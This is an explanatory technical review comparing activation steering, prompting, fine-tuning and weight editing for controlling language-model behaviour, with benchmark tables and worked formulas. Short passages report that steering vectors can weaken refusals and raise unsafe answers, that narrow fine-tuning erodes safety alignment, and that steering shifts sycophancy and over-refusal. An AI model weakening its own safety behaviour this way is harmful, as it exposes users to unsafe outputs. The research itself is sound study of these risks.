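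For the addition test, the researchers chose 60 concepts: ten categories, such as "vegetable", and five members of each, such as "carrot". The models answered generic requests like "Tell a story" 1,000 times for every concept and method. For prompting, the researchers simply told the model that it was an expert on the concept. For SFT, they trained a small LoRA adapter on 400 sentences about the concept. For CAA, ITI and Linear-AcT, they contrasted the same sentences with sentences about other concepts.

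On the base models, steering could introduce the concept, but doing so made the replies less fluent and less faithful to the request. Linear-AcT made SmolLM3 repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". CAA offered the best compromise among the three steering methods. Prompting and SFT produced more fluent replies that were also more relevant to the concept than steering did.

Steering hardly raised the concept scores of the instruction-tuned models. Fluency stayed near its maximum, and most replies were indistinguishable from those of the unmodified model. This suggests that the interventions were too weak and that higher strengths might have had more effect. AxBench gives some support for this explanation, since ReFT-r1 did steer instruction-tuned Gemma models when Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept. But a provider can't assume that settings that work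 on a base model will also work on the chat version it uses.

The ranking reversed when Macocco and colleagues tested toxicity removal, using inputs designed to provoke toxic text. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or SFT did, often by a large margin, although the effect was again weaker on instruction-tuned models. One possible reason is that the provocation weakens the effect of an instruction to be polite in the same input, whereas a steering vector acts on the activations whatever the input contains.

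This advantage appeared only on toxicity, which was the only removal task. The researchers told the judge to ignore relevance and coherence when it rated toxicity, so a harmless reply that made no sense would have counted as a complete success. The judge's safety training also often stopped it from scoring whether these replies followed the instruction. Macocco and colleagues note that more sophisticated prompts might do better than the ten they tried.

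### How far to trust the judge

Macocco and colleagues checked their judge, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, against their own ratings of 1,200 replies from the addition test, which they rated without knowing which method had produced each one. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.78 for concepts, 0.62 for fluency and only 0.46 for instructions. On a separate set of 200 replies from the removal test, it was 0.86 for toxicity.

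Much of the disagreement about instruction scores came from replies that only elaborated on the request, such as defining the word "belief" when asked to "Explain a belief". The human raters usually gave such replies a 1, while the judge gave them a 2. The judge gave the top instruction score to 72% of all replies, so it is poor at detecting small losses in relevance.

*Steering LLMs?* describes the opposite error in AxBench's concept scores, where some replies clearly matched the target topic but still received 0. Because AxBench combines scores with a harmonic mean, each of these errors also makes the overall score 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave some replies higher scores than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge was biased towards any method. GPT-4o-mini judged FLAS's replies and also wrote the responses FLAS was trained on, so FLAS would benefit if the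 judge gives higher scores to text like its own.

None of AxBench's three scores measures truth, although an internet provider would much rather have an informal assistant than one that invents statistics. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, the model had to mention numbers while explaining why stars are hard to see from a city. The FLAS reply made a claim about 181,000 artificial lights and suggested that rural areas "might exhibit 75 stars". The judge gave it 2 for following the instruction and 1.2 overall. The prompted reply explained light pollution conventionally but left out the numbers, and scored 0.

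Simpler measures can replace some of the judge's work, but the one most often used to check fluency in steering papers, perplexity, did badly in Macocco and colleagues' tests. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Across 48 combinations of model and method, it had zero correlation with the judge's fluency scores. Endless repetition is easy to predict, so a reply that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.3. A stable perplexity is therefore weak evidence that steering has left a model's writing intact. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.81.

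### Combining a vector with a prompt

The provider can use an instruction and a steering vector together. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested them separately and together on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and tried to control topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means from 100 pairs of texts.

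In their tests of Llama 3 1B on news articles, the average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. Steering raised it less at strength 1, to 0.20, but more at strength 2, to 0.79. On the 8B Llama, summaries became less similar to human-written references at sentiment steering strengths above 1.5. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. It was also better than steering at making the 1B model's language more complex.

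On larger models, prompting caught up and the two methods controlled the text about equally well. Braun and colleagues also found that larger models responded better to steering and were damaged less by it, whereas Macocco and colleagues found larger models harder to steer. The two studies differed in their targets and settings, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for other tasks.

Combining a prompt with a weak steering vector gave the best balance between shifting sentiment and preserving summary quality. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. Above strength 1, the combination could damage summaries more than steering alone did. At high strengths, steered models invented events to match the requested mood and then began to repeat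 themselves.

Braun and colleagues also tried turning off the steering vector at any token where the activation was already further in the target direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control, so it was not clearly better than using a lower strength.

### Reasoning, tool use, answer length and safety

Summaries and added concepts are fairly forgiving tests, because many different replies can succeed. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, published in October, set tasks that mostly have a right answer. They compared prompting with CAA, ITI, classifier directions and two methods based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. They also tested SAE features on Gemma. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of successes without any intervention, with prompting and with the best internal method:

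| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a format | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
| First decision about a tool | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| Decision and follow-up | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tool use over several turns | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
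| Mathematics, MATH500 | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Mathematics, AMC 2023 | 60.0 / 57.5 / 60.0 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 35.0 | 12.5 / 7.5 / 15.0 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 20.0 / 26.7 | 6.7 / 6.7 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Recognising unsafe actions | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

The best internal method differs from cell to cell. Picking it after seeing the results overstates how well steering would work in practice, because a developer would have to choose a method beforehand.

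Prompting had its clearest advantage on formats such as writing only in lowercase or leaving out commas. The researchers built each steering vector from questions with and without the instruction, then tested whether it could make the model follow the instruction when the prompt left it out. Lowercase was among the easier targets, but no internal method got a model to end its reply with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!".

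In the tool-use tests, the model had to call a tool, ask for missing information or recognise that no suitable tool was available. Three steering methods slightly beat prompting at the first decision on Qwen. But prompting was better on all three models when success also required a correct tool call after the model received the missing information or tool. In longer interactions, the best steering method completed slightly more of the 600 conversations than prompting did, with 63 against 57 on Qwen and seven against six on Gemma.

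The gains in mathematics were similarly modest. Cai and colleagues computed the vectors from the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the models' own attempts at MATH500 problems. On 280 other MATH500 problems, the best method solved eight more than the unmodified model for Qwen, nine more for Llama and two more for Gemma. The rise from 10% to 26.7% on AIME amounts to five extra correct answers, because that test has only 30 problems. The same method solved no additional AMC problems on Qwen. On Llama, it raised the AMC score but lowered the AIME score.

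Prompting was much better at shortening the models' reasoning. It cut Qwen's reasoning by 41.5%, while accuracy fell from 80.6% to 77.0%. The best steering method cut it by only 3.2%, with accuracy at 81.8%. For Llama, prompting cut reasoning by 29.6%, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.2%. Steering cut it by 22.8%, but accuracy fell to 33.8%.

In the safety test, the models labelled an agent's next command as safe or unsafe. Steering slightly beat prompting on two of the three models, but most scores in the table are below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The best are barely above it, so an operator couldn't rely on any of these versions to catch dangerous commands.

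### Which targets favour which method

An instruction can specify both what to do and when to do it, such as adding a particular sentence at the end. A fixed steering vector pushes every token in the same direction and contains no information about where the reply should end. This may explain why steering sometimes produced lowercase text but never the closing sentence. Prompting is therefore better suited to formats, tool calls and other exact requirements.

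Tone, sentiment and reading level apply to a whole text, so they are better suited to a constant steering vector. For formal replies from a capable chat model, it makes sense to start with an instruction, which is likely to work and leaves quality almost unchanged. If a small model keeps using casual language despite the instruction, adding a weak steering vector is worth testing. A company that needs to steer a small model toward thousands of different concepts has more reason to consider FLAS.

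The case for steering is strongest when the user's input itself makes unwanted behaviour more likely, although the evidence covers only toxicity. A developer using a steering vector to improve reasoning would need to test it on new problems from the intended use, because gains on one set of problems often failed to carry over to another.

It is harder to say which targets favour fine-tuning, because the experiments used little or none of it. Wu and colleagues trained on 72 responses per concept, Macocco and colleagues trained their LoRA additions for 30 steps, and the other two comparisons left fine-tuning out. The two that included it show that a little training can add a topic about as well as a simple prompt, but they didn't test how well a provider could do with several thousand good conversations of its own.

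## What else changes when a model is steered or fine-tuned

Making an assistant write formally is no improvement if it also starts giving wrong advice about routers. Internal control is supposed to be good at avoiding such side effects. The argument is that a model represents different concepts as separate directions in activation space, so moving an activation along one direction doesn't change the others. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change every weight.

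Ostermann and colleagues rate steering highly for specificity, but they list overlapping representations as an open problem because steering one concept may change others that share its direction.

### How separate the directions are

Suppose a classifier measures politeness by computing $h \cdot u$, where $h$ is the activation and $u$ is a vector of length 1. Steering changes this reading to

$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot u = h \cdot u + \alpha (v \cdot u).$$

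If $\alpha v$ = (1,0) and $u$ = (0.6,0.8), the politeness reading rises by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The reading would stay the same only if $u$ were perpendicular to $v$, as (0,1) is.

For vectors of length 1, $v \cdot u$ is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the directions for unrelated concepts could easily be nearly orthogonal, but those for related concepts often overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlations between the directions for several personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness.

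A developer can remove the overlap by subtracting $(v \cdot u)u$ from the steering vector. In the example, this gives (1,0) − 0.6 × (0.6,0.8) = (0.64,−0.48). The politeness reading no longer changes, but the vector now moves the first number by only 0.64 instead of 1 and lowers the second by 0.48. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* made all its trait directions perpendicular, steering became much less effective.

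Some overlap between traits may be tolerable. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also affected carelessness, a correlated trait, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the intended effect.

Nearly perpendicular directions don't guarantee separate behaviours either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference. The highest cosine between any two was 0.086, but steering one trait changed others. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for critical roles could achieve 68–98% of the effect of a CAA vector made to reduce sycophancy, although their cosines with it were all between −0.17 and 0.17.

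The calculation above covers only the layer where steering happens, and later layers transform the change. If they turn (1,0) into (1,0.5), the input to a classifier that uses the second number at a later layer changes by 0.5, even though that number didn't change at the steered layer. Moving the intervention to another layer doesn't reliably help. In *ORBIT* (2026), the same two directions could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

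### Forecasting side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) examined how common side effects are by measuring 67 behaviours, ranging from concise answers to recognising harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 for the three models, respectively.

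Each model answered 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four samples at each strength. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues fitted a line to show how each score changed with strength. This produced a matrix of cross-effects, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering with random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects did not come from disturbing the model in general.

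These figures cover the whole range from the strongest push against a behaviour to the strongest push towards it. A provider that only steers towards formality might therefore see about half as much change, and many side effects would be hard to notice in a single reply. The largest would be obvious, such as the 1.09-point change in the score for taking initiative when Gemma-3-4B was steered towards clear explanations of policy.

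A single pattern, ranging from elaborate to terse replies, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so the pattern involved more than length.

The cosine similarity between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours held out of the analysis, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, while the side effects can differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

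Steering towards one trait can raise the reading for a second, while steering towards the second lowers the reading for the first, because the vector that produces a behaviour can differ from the one that detects it. Suppose the steering vectors are (1,0) for thoroughness and (−0.5,1) for uncertainty, and the classifiers use (1,0) for thoroughness and (0.5,1) for uncertainty. Steering towards thoroughness then raises the uncertainty reading by 0.5, but steering towards uncertainty lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.5.

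Ong and colleagues therefore forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ with

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector, and $r_j$ is a classifier for the other behaviour a few layers later. The matrix $W$ is a linear approximation of what the layers in between do to an activation. The researchers fitted $W$ and the classifiers using at most 2,039 ordinary replies per model, whereas the full matrix required about 128,000 steered replies.

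The predicted ranking of a new steering vector's side effects had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for a ranking based on plain cosine similarity. Among the strongest 10% of predicted effects, the predicted direction was right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The method was less good at predicting how much each behaviour would change. A simple average of each behaviour's changes under other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately, although computing it requires steering experiments. The scores are also uncertain, because one researcher's blind ratings reached the target level of agreement with the judge on only four of 15 behaviours. A provider can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

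### Comparing side effects with SteerScope

Prompts and fine-tuning also have side effects, so the cross-effects of steering alone don't show which approach is more precise. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, published in October 2026, introduced the SteerScope test suite to compare the approaches directly. SteerScope tests 23 methods, including LoRA, SFT and two kinds of prompting, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, using a task from AxBench.

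SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept score, which measures efficacy. Eleven measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the user's request
- general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on the choice of examples.

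To combine the side effects, the researchers divided the loss on each metric by that metric's range and took a plain average:

$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on metric } j}{\text{range of metric } j}.$$

A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of ten percentage points. The composite can be low even when a method causes a serious loss in one area. For example, a method that lost 0.55 on mathematics and nothing elsewhere would have a composite of only 0.05.

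No steering method was more effective than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect. PSR, the strongest learned method, imitates a prompt's effect and here acted at every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. Methods that only compute averages or select SAE features usually balanced effectiveness and side effects less well than trained methods.

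The next table gives separate results for 50 text concepts. In each cell, the first number is for English requests and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each number is the change from the unmodified model's score, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the overall gain uses AxBench's harmonic mean.

| Model and method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain |
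|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| 2B, LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
| 2B, PSR at every layer | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 1.03 / 0.98 |
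| 9B, LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| 9B, PSR at every layer | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 1.18 / 1.13 |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.30 |

PSR beat prompting on AxBench's overall score in every case, so its disadvantage appears only in a wider set of tests. The concept usually carried over well to other languages, but replies became less relevant. LoRA had the same problem, and on the larger model its loss of relevance rose from 0.19 in English to 0.51 in the other languages. A provider serving customers in several languages would need to test each one, whichever method it used.

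PSR also needed a lot of data to do this well. When the researchers cut the training set from 144 labelled examples per concept to 24, PSR's overall gain on the larger model was 0.91, compared with 1.06 for prompting and 0.09 for LoRA.

Steering sometimes improved abilities it was not meant to change. At low strengths, several vectors raised the smaller model's score on a general knowledge test, and reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. These side effects suggest that the steered concept and the ability overlap inside the model.

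Supporters of steering can reply that its strength can be adjusted, so a developer who needs a very strong effect can get it by accepting more side effects. The results support this on the 2-billion-parameter model, where PSR's concept gain was well above that of either prompting method. On the 9-billion-parameter model, a blunt prompt to mention the concept even if it made no sense produced a gain of 1.45, slightly more than PSR's 1.41, but it reduced relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for PSR. Steering can still be the better choice when the concept matters more than anything else.

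SteerScope's limits make it risky to apply the ranking elsewhere. Both models are small and date from 2024. The methods that steer one layer all used layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% through the larger one. To save compute, SteerScope trained and tested SFT on just 20 concepts. The task also asks models to bring in unrelated topics, which almost inevitably makes replies less relevant, whereas making a reply formal need not.

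Weighting all the side effects equally is also debatable, since a bank might care far more about truthfulness than fluency. The researchers tried a million random sets of weights on each model. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, this still held for 89% of the sets on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

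### Changes in safety behaviour

Steering vectors for harmless traits can change how a model handles harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. Li and Kasneci (2026) report in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that such steering can affect both compliance with unsafe requests and refusals of harmless ones.

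Li and Kasneci then looked for a way to prevent this. On Qwen2.5-7B, their steering vectors raised the average share of attacks that produced unsafe answers from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the direction best known for controlling refusal from the vectors lowered the share only to 33.6%. They instead used optimisation to find the part of each vector that weakened refusals, while limiting any loss of the intended effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. Removing that part lowered the share to 15.7%, below the unsteered model's.

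This side effect was therefore largely separable from the intended effect, which supports a weaker form of the precision argument. But a developer has to know which side effect to look for and have prompts that test for it. Cosine similarity may not help predict it. Li and Kasneci cite earlier evidence that a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts the damage, but Ong and colleagues found that it did not reliably predict changes in refusal.

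Other kinds of behaviour can shift as well. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to reduce bias, hallucination or refusal, then tested them on 18 datasets. They summarised the unintended changes as

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring counts improvements as well as losses, and gives large changes more weight.

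Every steering method Siu and colleagues tested caused substantial entanglement, meaning changes in behaviours it wasn't meant to affect, even though they had discarded settings that greatly altered the model's output probabilities on ordinary requests. Social behaviours, such as resisting flattery, were the most vulnerable. Steering against hallucination moved expressed political views to the right on one model and to the left on another, by up to 28 percentage points. They didn't test prompting or fine-tuning in the same way, but they cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety and that RLHF can increase sycophancy.

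### Forgetting after fine-tuning

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities while learning something new. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their originals. Sixteen were popular mathematics or coding models that anyone can download, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

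One of the fine-tuned nutrition models replied to the message "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Before fine-tuning, one model recognised 99.6% of messages unrelated to food as such, but afterwards it recognised only 10.7%. The models were trained on English data, and the share of replies in the customer's own language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

Comparing the 33.2-point loss with SteerScope's composite of 0.12 doesn't show that steering is safer, because the tests differ and the fine-tuned models had learned far more than how to mention a topic. The mathematics models, for example, improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on a competition test.

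Tang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then wrote the final reply. This recovered 94.2% of the loss in general abilities and kept 92.0% of the improvement on the new tasks. The method needs no further training, but the provider has to run two models for every request.

Training with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size can avoid much of the forgetting, according to *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026). The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each change. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, lowering both reduced the score on a tool-use task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older abilities.

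Developers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead chose the settings that maximised the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities. When the new task was answering science questions, these settings raised the science score by 34.6 points and lowered the score on older abilities by 1.4. The settings with the best science score would have raised it by another 2.2 points but lowered the score on older abilities by another 7.1.

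Legal questions were harder. Ordinary SFT gained 23.3 points there but lost 9.9, and keeping the loss within two points reduced the gain to 7.3. Self-distillation gained more (26.7 points) and lost less (5.4). In this method, the model writes its own answers during training, and a copy that has seen the example answer guides it towards better ones.

Most of the forgetting appeared when models had to write something, such as code or a solution to a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a provider that checked only those could miss the forgetting. The training loss and the distance the weights had moved were not useful warning signs either. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine abilities.

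*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to training examples that contradict a confident prediction. Suppose the model gives "Hey" a probability of 0.98 and "Good" 0.01, and the training example begins with "Good". The training signal for each logit is the difference between the desired probability and the current one, so it pushes "Good" up by 0.99 and "Hey" down by 0.98. If the model had been unsure and given ten words 0.1 each, "Good" would still be pushed up by 0.9, but each of the others would be pushed down by only 0.1. Ignoring the tokens where the model confidently disagreed nearly eliminated the forgetting in a pilot test. This might weaken formality training, because some of those tokens are where the provider wants to replace a casual word.

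Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it trains on the model's own outputs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning, but it also forgot more, and SFT disrupted more of the attention heads behind its earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues show that such comparisons depend a lot on the settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found a version of SFT that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

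### Undoing a change

Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility as how far a developer can undo or adjust a change without lasting effects on the model. They note that researchers rarely measure it because the answer often seems obvious. For most methods it is, provided that the developer has kept the original weights:

| Method | How to undo it | How to weaken it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
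| Prompting, RAG | Remove the text | Rewrite the instruction or change the documents | Earlier replies in the conversation |
| Activation steering | Stop changing activations | Lower the steering strength | Earlier replies and cached keys and values |
| LoRA, not merged | Unload the addition | Multiply $BA$ by a number below 1 | Earlier replies and cached keys and values |
| Full fine-tuning, merged LoRA | Reload the old weights | Train again, or mix old and new weights | Earlier replies and cached keys and values |
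| Editing selected weights | Restore the old values | Apply part of the edit | Earlier replies and cached keys and values |

Steering is easier to switch off than full fine-tuning, especially for one request in a shared batch. But it has little advantage over an unmerged LoRA, whose strength can also be adjusted. With any of these methods, a provider that wants the model to return fully to casual replies should start a new conversation and clear the cache.

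Fine-tuning is much harder to reverse without the original weights. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tried to repair models that had learned harmful behaviour from a narrow set of examples. Further training on harmless data reduced their misalignment score to 40.8, and the best steering vector reduced it to 50.4, but neither restored the original behaviour. The steering vector also required activations from the original model, and a developer who still had that model could go back to using it.

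## Updating facts by editing weights, fine-tuning or retrieval

Sometimes a provider wants to change a single fact in a model and leave everything else alone. Suppose an internet provider called Northline has replaced its chief executive, Paul Berg, with Maria Lind. A model that learned about the company from older text will keep naming Berg. Northline can edit the few weights that seem to store the fact, train the model on the news, or put the news in the model's input when someone asks. Only weight editing counts as internal control here. Its appeal is precision, because changing one fact should require only a small change in one place.

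### Four tests of an updated fact

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, judge an update by four criteria, each of which asks a different kind of question:

| Criterion | Question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Who is the chief executive of Northline?" | Maria Lind |
| Generalization | "Who runs Northline these days?" | Maria Lind |
| Locality | "Where is Northline's head office?" | The same answer as before |
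| Portability | "Where did Northline's chief executive go to university?" | Maria Lind's university |

Each score is the percentage of questions with the correct result. Portability also covers other names for the company and reversed questions, such as "Which company does Maria Lind run?". Locality questions are often about the same subject as the edit, which makes them harder. In one test, researchers edit the model to say that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, then ask it for his mother's name. They use false facts like this one because the model can't have learned them in training.

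### Changing one fact with ROME

The best-known editing methods first locate where a fact is stored and then edit those weights. They treat the last matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The matrix multiplies a list of numbers $k$, the key, to produce the value, $v = Wk$. On this view, the key for "Northline" retrieves a value that contains the model's information about the company, including who runs it.

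*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers change activations at different tokens and layers to find where a change best steers the answer, which is often at the last token of the subject's name, in a few MLP layers. They run the model on "The chief executive of Northline is" and record the key $k$ at that token. Then they use gradient descent to adjust the matrix's output until they find a new value, $v_*$, that makes the model continue with "Maria Lind".

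The remaining step is to change $W$ so that $k$ produces $v_*$ while other keys produce nearly the same values as before. For many facts at once, Liu and colleagues write the goal as minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert (W + \Delta)k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, the $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and new values of the edited facts, and the $k_j$ are keys from ordinary text. With a single fact, and with $\lambda$ shrinking to zero, the solution is the update used by ROME, the method that established this approach:

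$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}, \qquad C = \sum_j k_j k_j^\top.$$

The change $\Delta$ is rank-one because it is the product of one column and one row. Multiplying $W + \Delta$ by $k$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which directions ordinary keys use most, and the formula puts more of the change into the directions they use less.

Suppose $W$ leaves a pair of numbers as it is, the key for Northline is (1,1), and the new value should be (3,1). If ordinary text uses both dimensions equally, ROME's change is

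$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This also changes the value for an unrelated key, (1,0), from (1,0) to (2,0). If $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so that ordinary text relies more on the first dimension, the top row of $\Delta$ becomes (0.4,1.6). The key for Northline still gives (3,1), but the unrelated value changes less, from (1,0) to (1.4,0).

Researchers disagree about whether a fact has a location like this. He and colleagues cite the competing view that many neurons contribute to each fact and each neuron contributes to many facts. If so, any edit would disturb other facts.

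### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It computes the new value at the last edited layer and divides the difference from the current value among the edited layers. If it edits layers 4 to 8, layer 4 receives a fifth of the difference, layer 5 receives a quarter of what remains, and so on until layer 8 receives the rest.

Dividing the gap this way assumes that a change made at layer 4 still points in the same direction when it reaches layer 8. Liu and colleagues tested this with 2,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. The cosine similarity between a change and its effect at layer 8 was 0.72 for changes made at layer 7 but only 0.34 for those made at layer 4, so the early layers contribute much less than intended. Their alternative finds the new value at the first edited layer, then runs the model forward to get targets for the later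 ones.

AlphaEdit protects other facts more strictly. It restricts $\Delta$ to the null space of the keys being preserved, meaning the directions those keys don't use. In the example, if (1,0) is the key to preserve, the change can act only on the second number. The top row of $\Delta$ becomes (0,2), so the key for Northline gives (3,1) and the value for (1,0) doesn't change. In a real model, ordinary text uses most directions at least a little, so AlphaEdit needs a threshold below which it treats a direction as unused.

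### Retrieval with selective contextual reasoning

He and colleagues propose leaving the weights alone. Their method, selective contextual reasoning (SCR), is a simple form of RAG:

1. Northline adds the sentence "Maria Lind is the chief executive of Northline" to a text file of updated facts.
2. When a question arrives, a retriever finds the stored sentences most similar to it.
3. The language model reads these sentences with the question and picks the one that best matches what the question asks, or replies that none is relevant.
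4. If it picked a sentence, the model answers with that sentence in its input as an updated fact. Otherwise it answers the question alone.

The third step exists because similarity does not reliably indicate relevance. "Where is Northline's head office?" closely resembles the stored sentence because both are about Northline, but the new chief executive has no bearing on the answer. When He and colleagues compared similarity scores, questions about other attributes of an edited subject scored so high that no cut-off could reliably separate them from questions about the edit.

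### Whether a local edit has local effects

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a weight change can be small in absolute terms and still be large compared with what the model normally does in a given direction. This is a mathematical reason to doubt the argument supporters of weight editing can make, that a rank-one change to one matrix, chosen to spare other keys, should have little effect elsewhere.

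To measure this, they run the unedited model on $n$ texts and collect the outputs of one MLP layer. A singular value decomposition sorts these outputs into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value $\sigma$ that is larger when the outputs vary more along it. The typical size of the output in a direction is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If an edit moves the output by $c$ in that direction, the relative change is

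$$R = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c|}{\sigma}.$$

When $n$ = 10,000 and $c$ = 0.01, the typical output in a direction with $\sigma$ = 500 is 5, so $R$ is 0.002 and the edit is negligible. In a direction with $\sigma$ = 0.1, the typical output is 0.001, so the same edit gives $R$ = 10 and far outweighs the original output.

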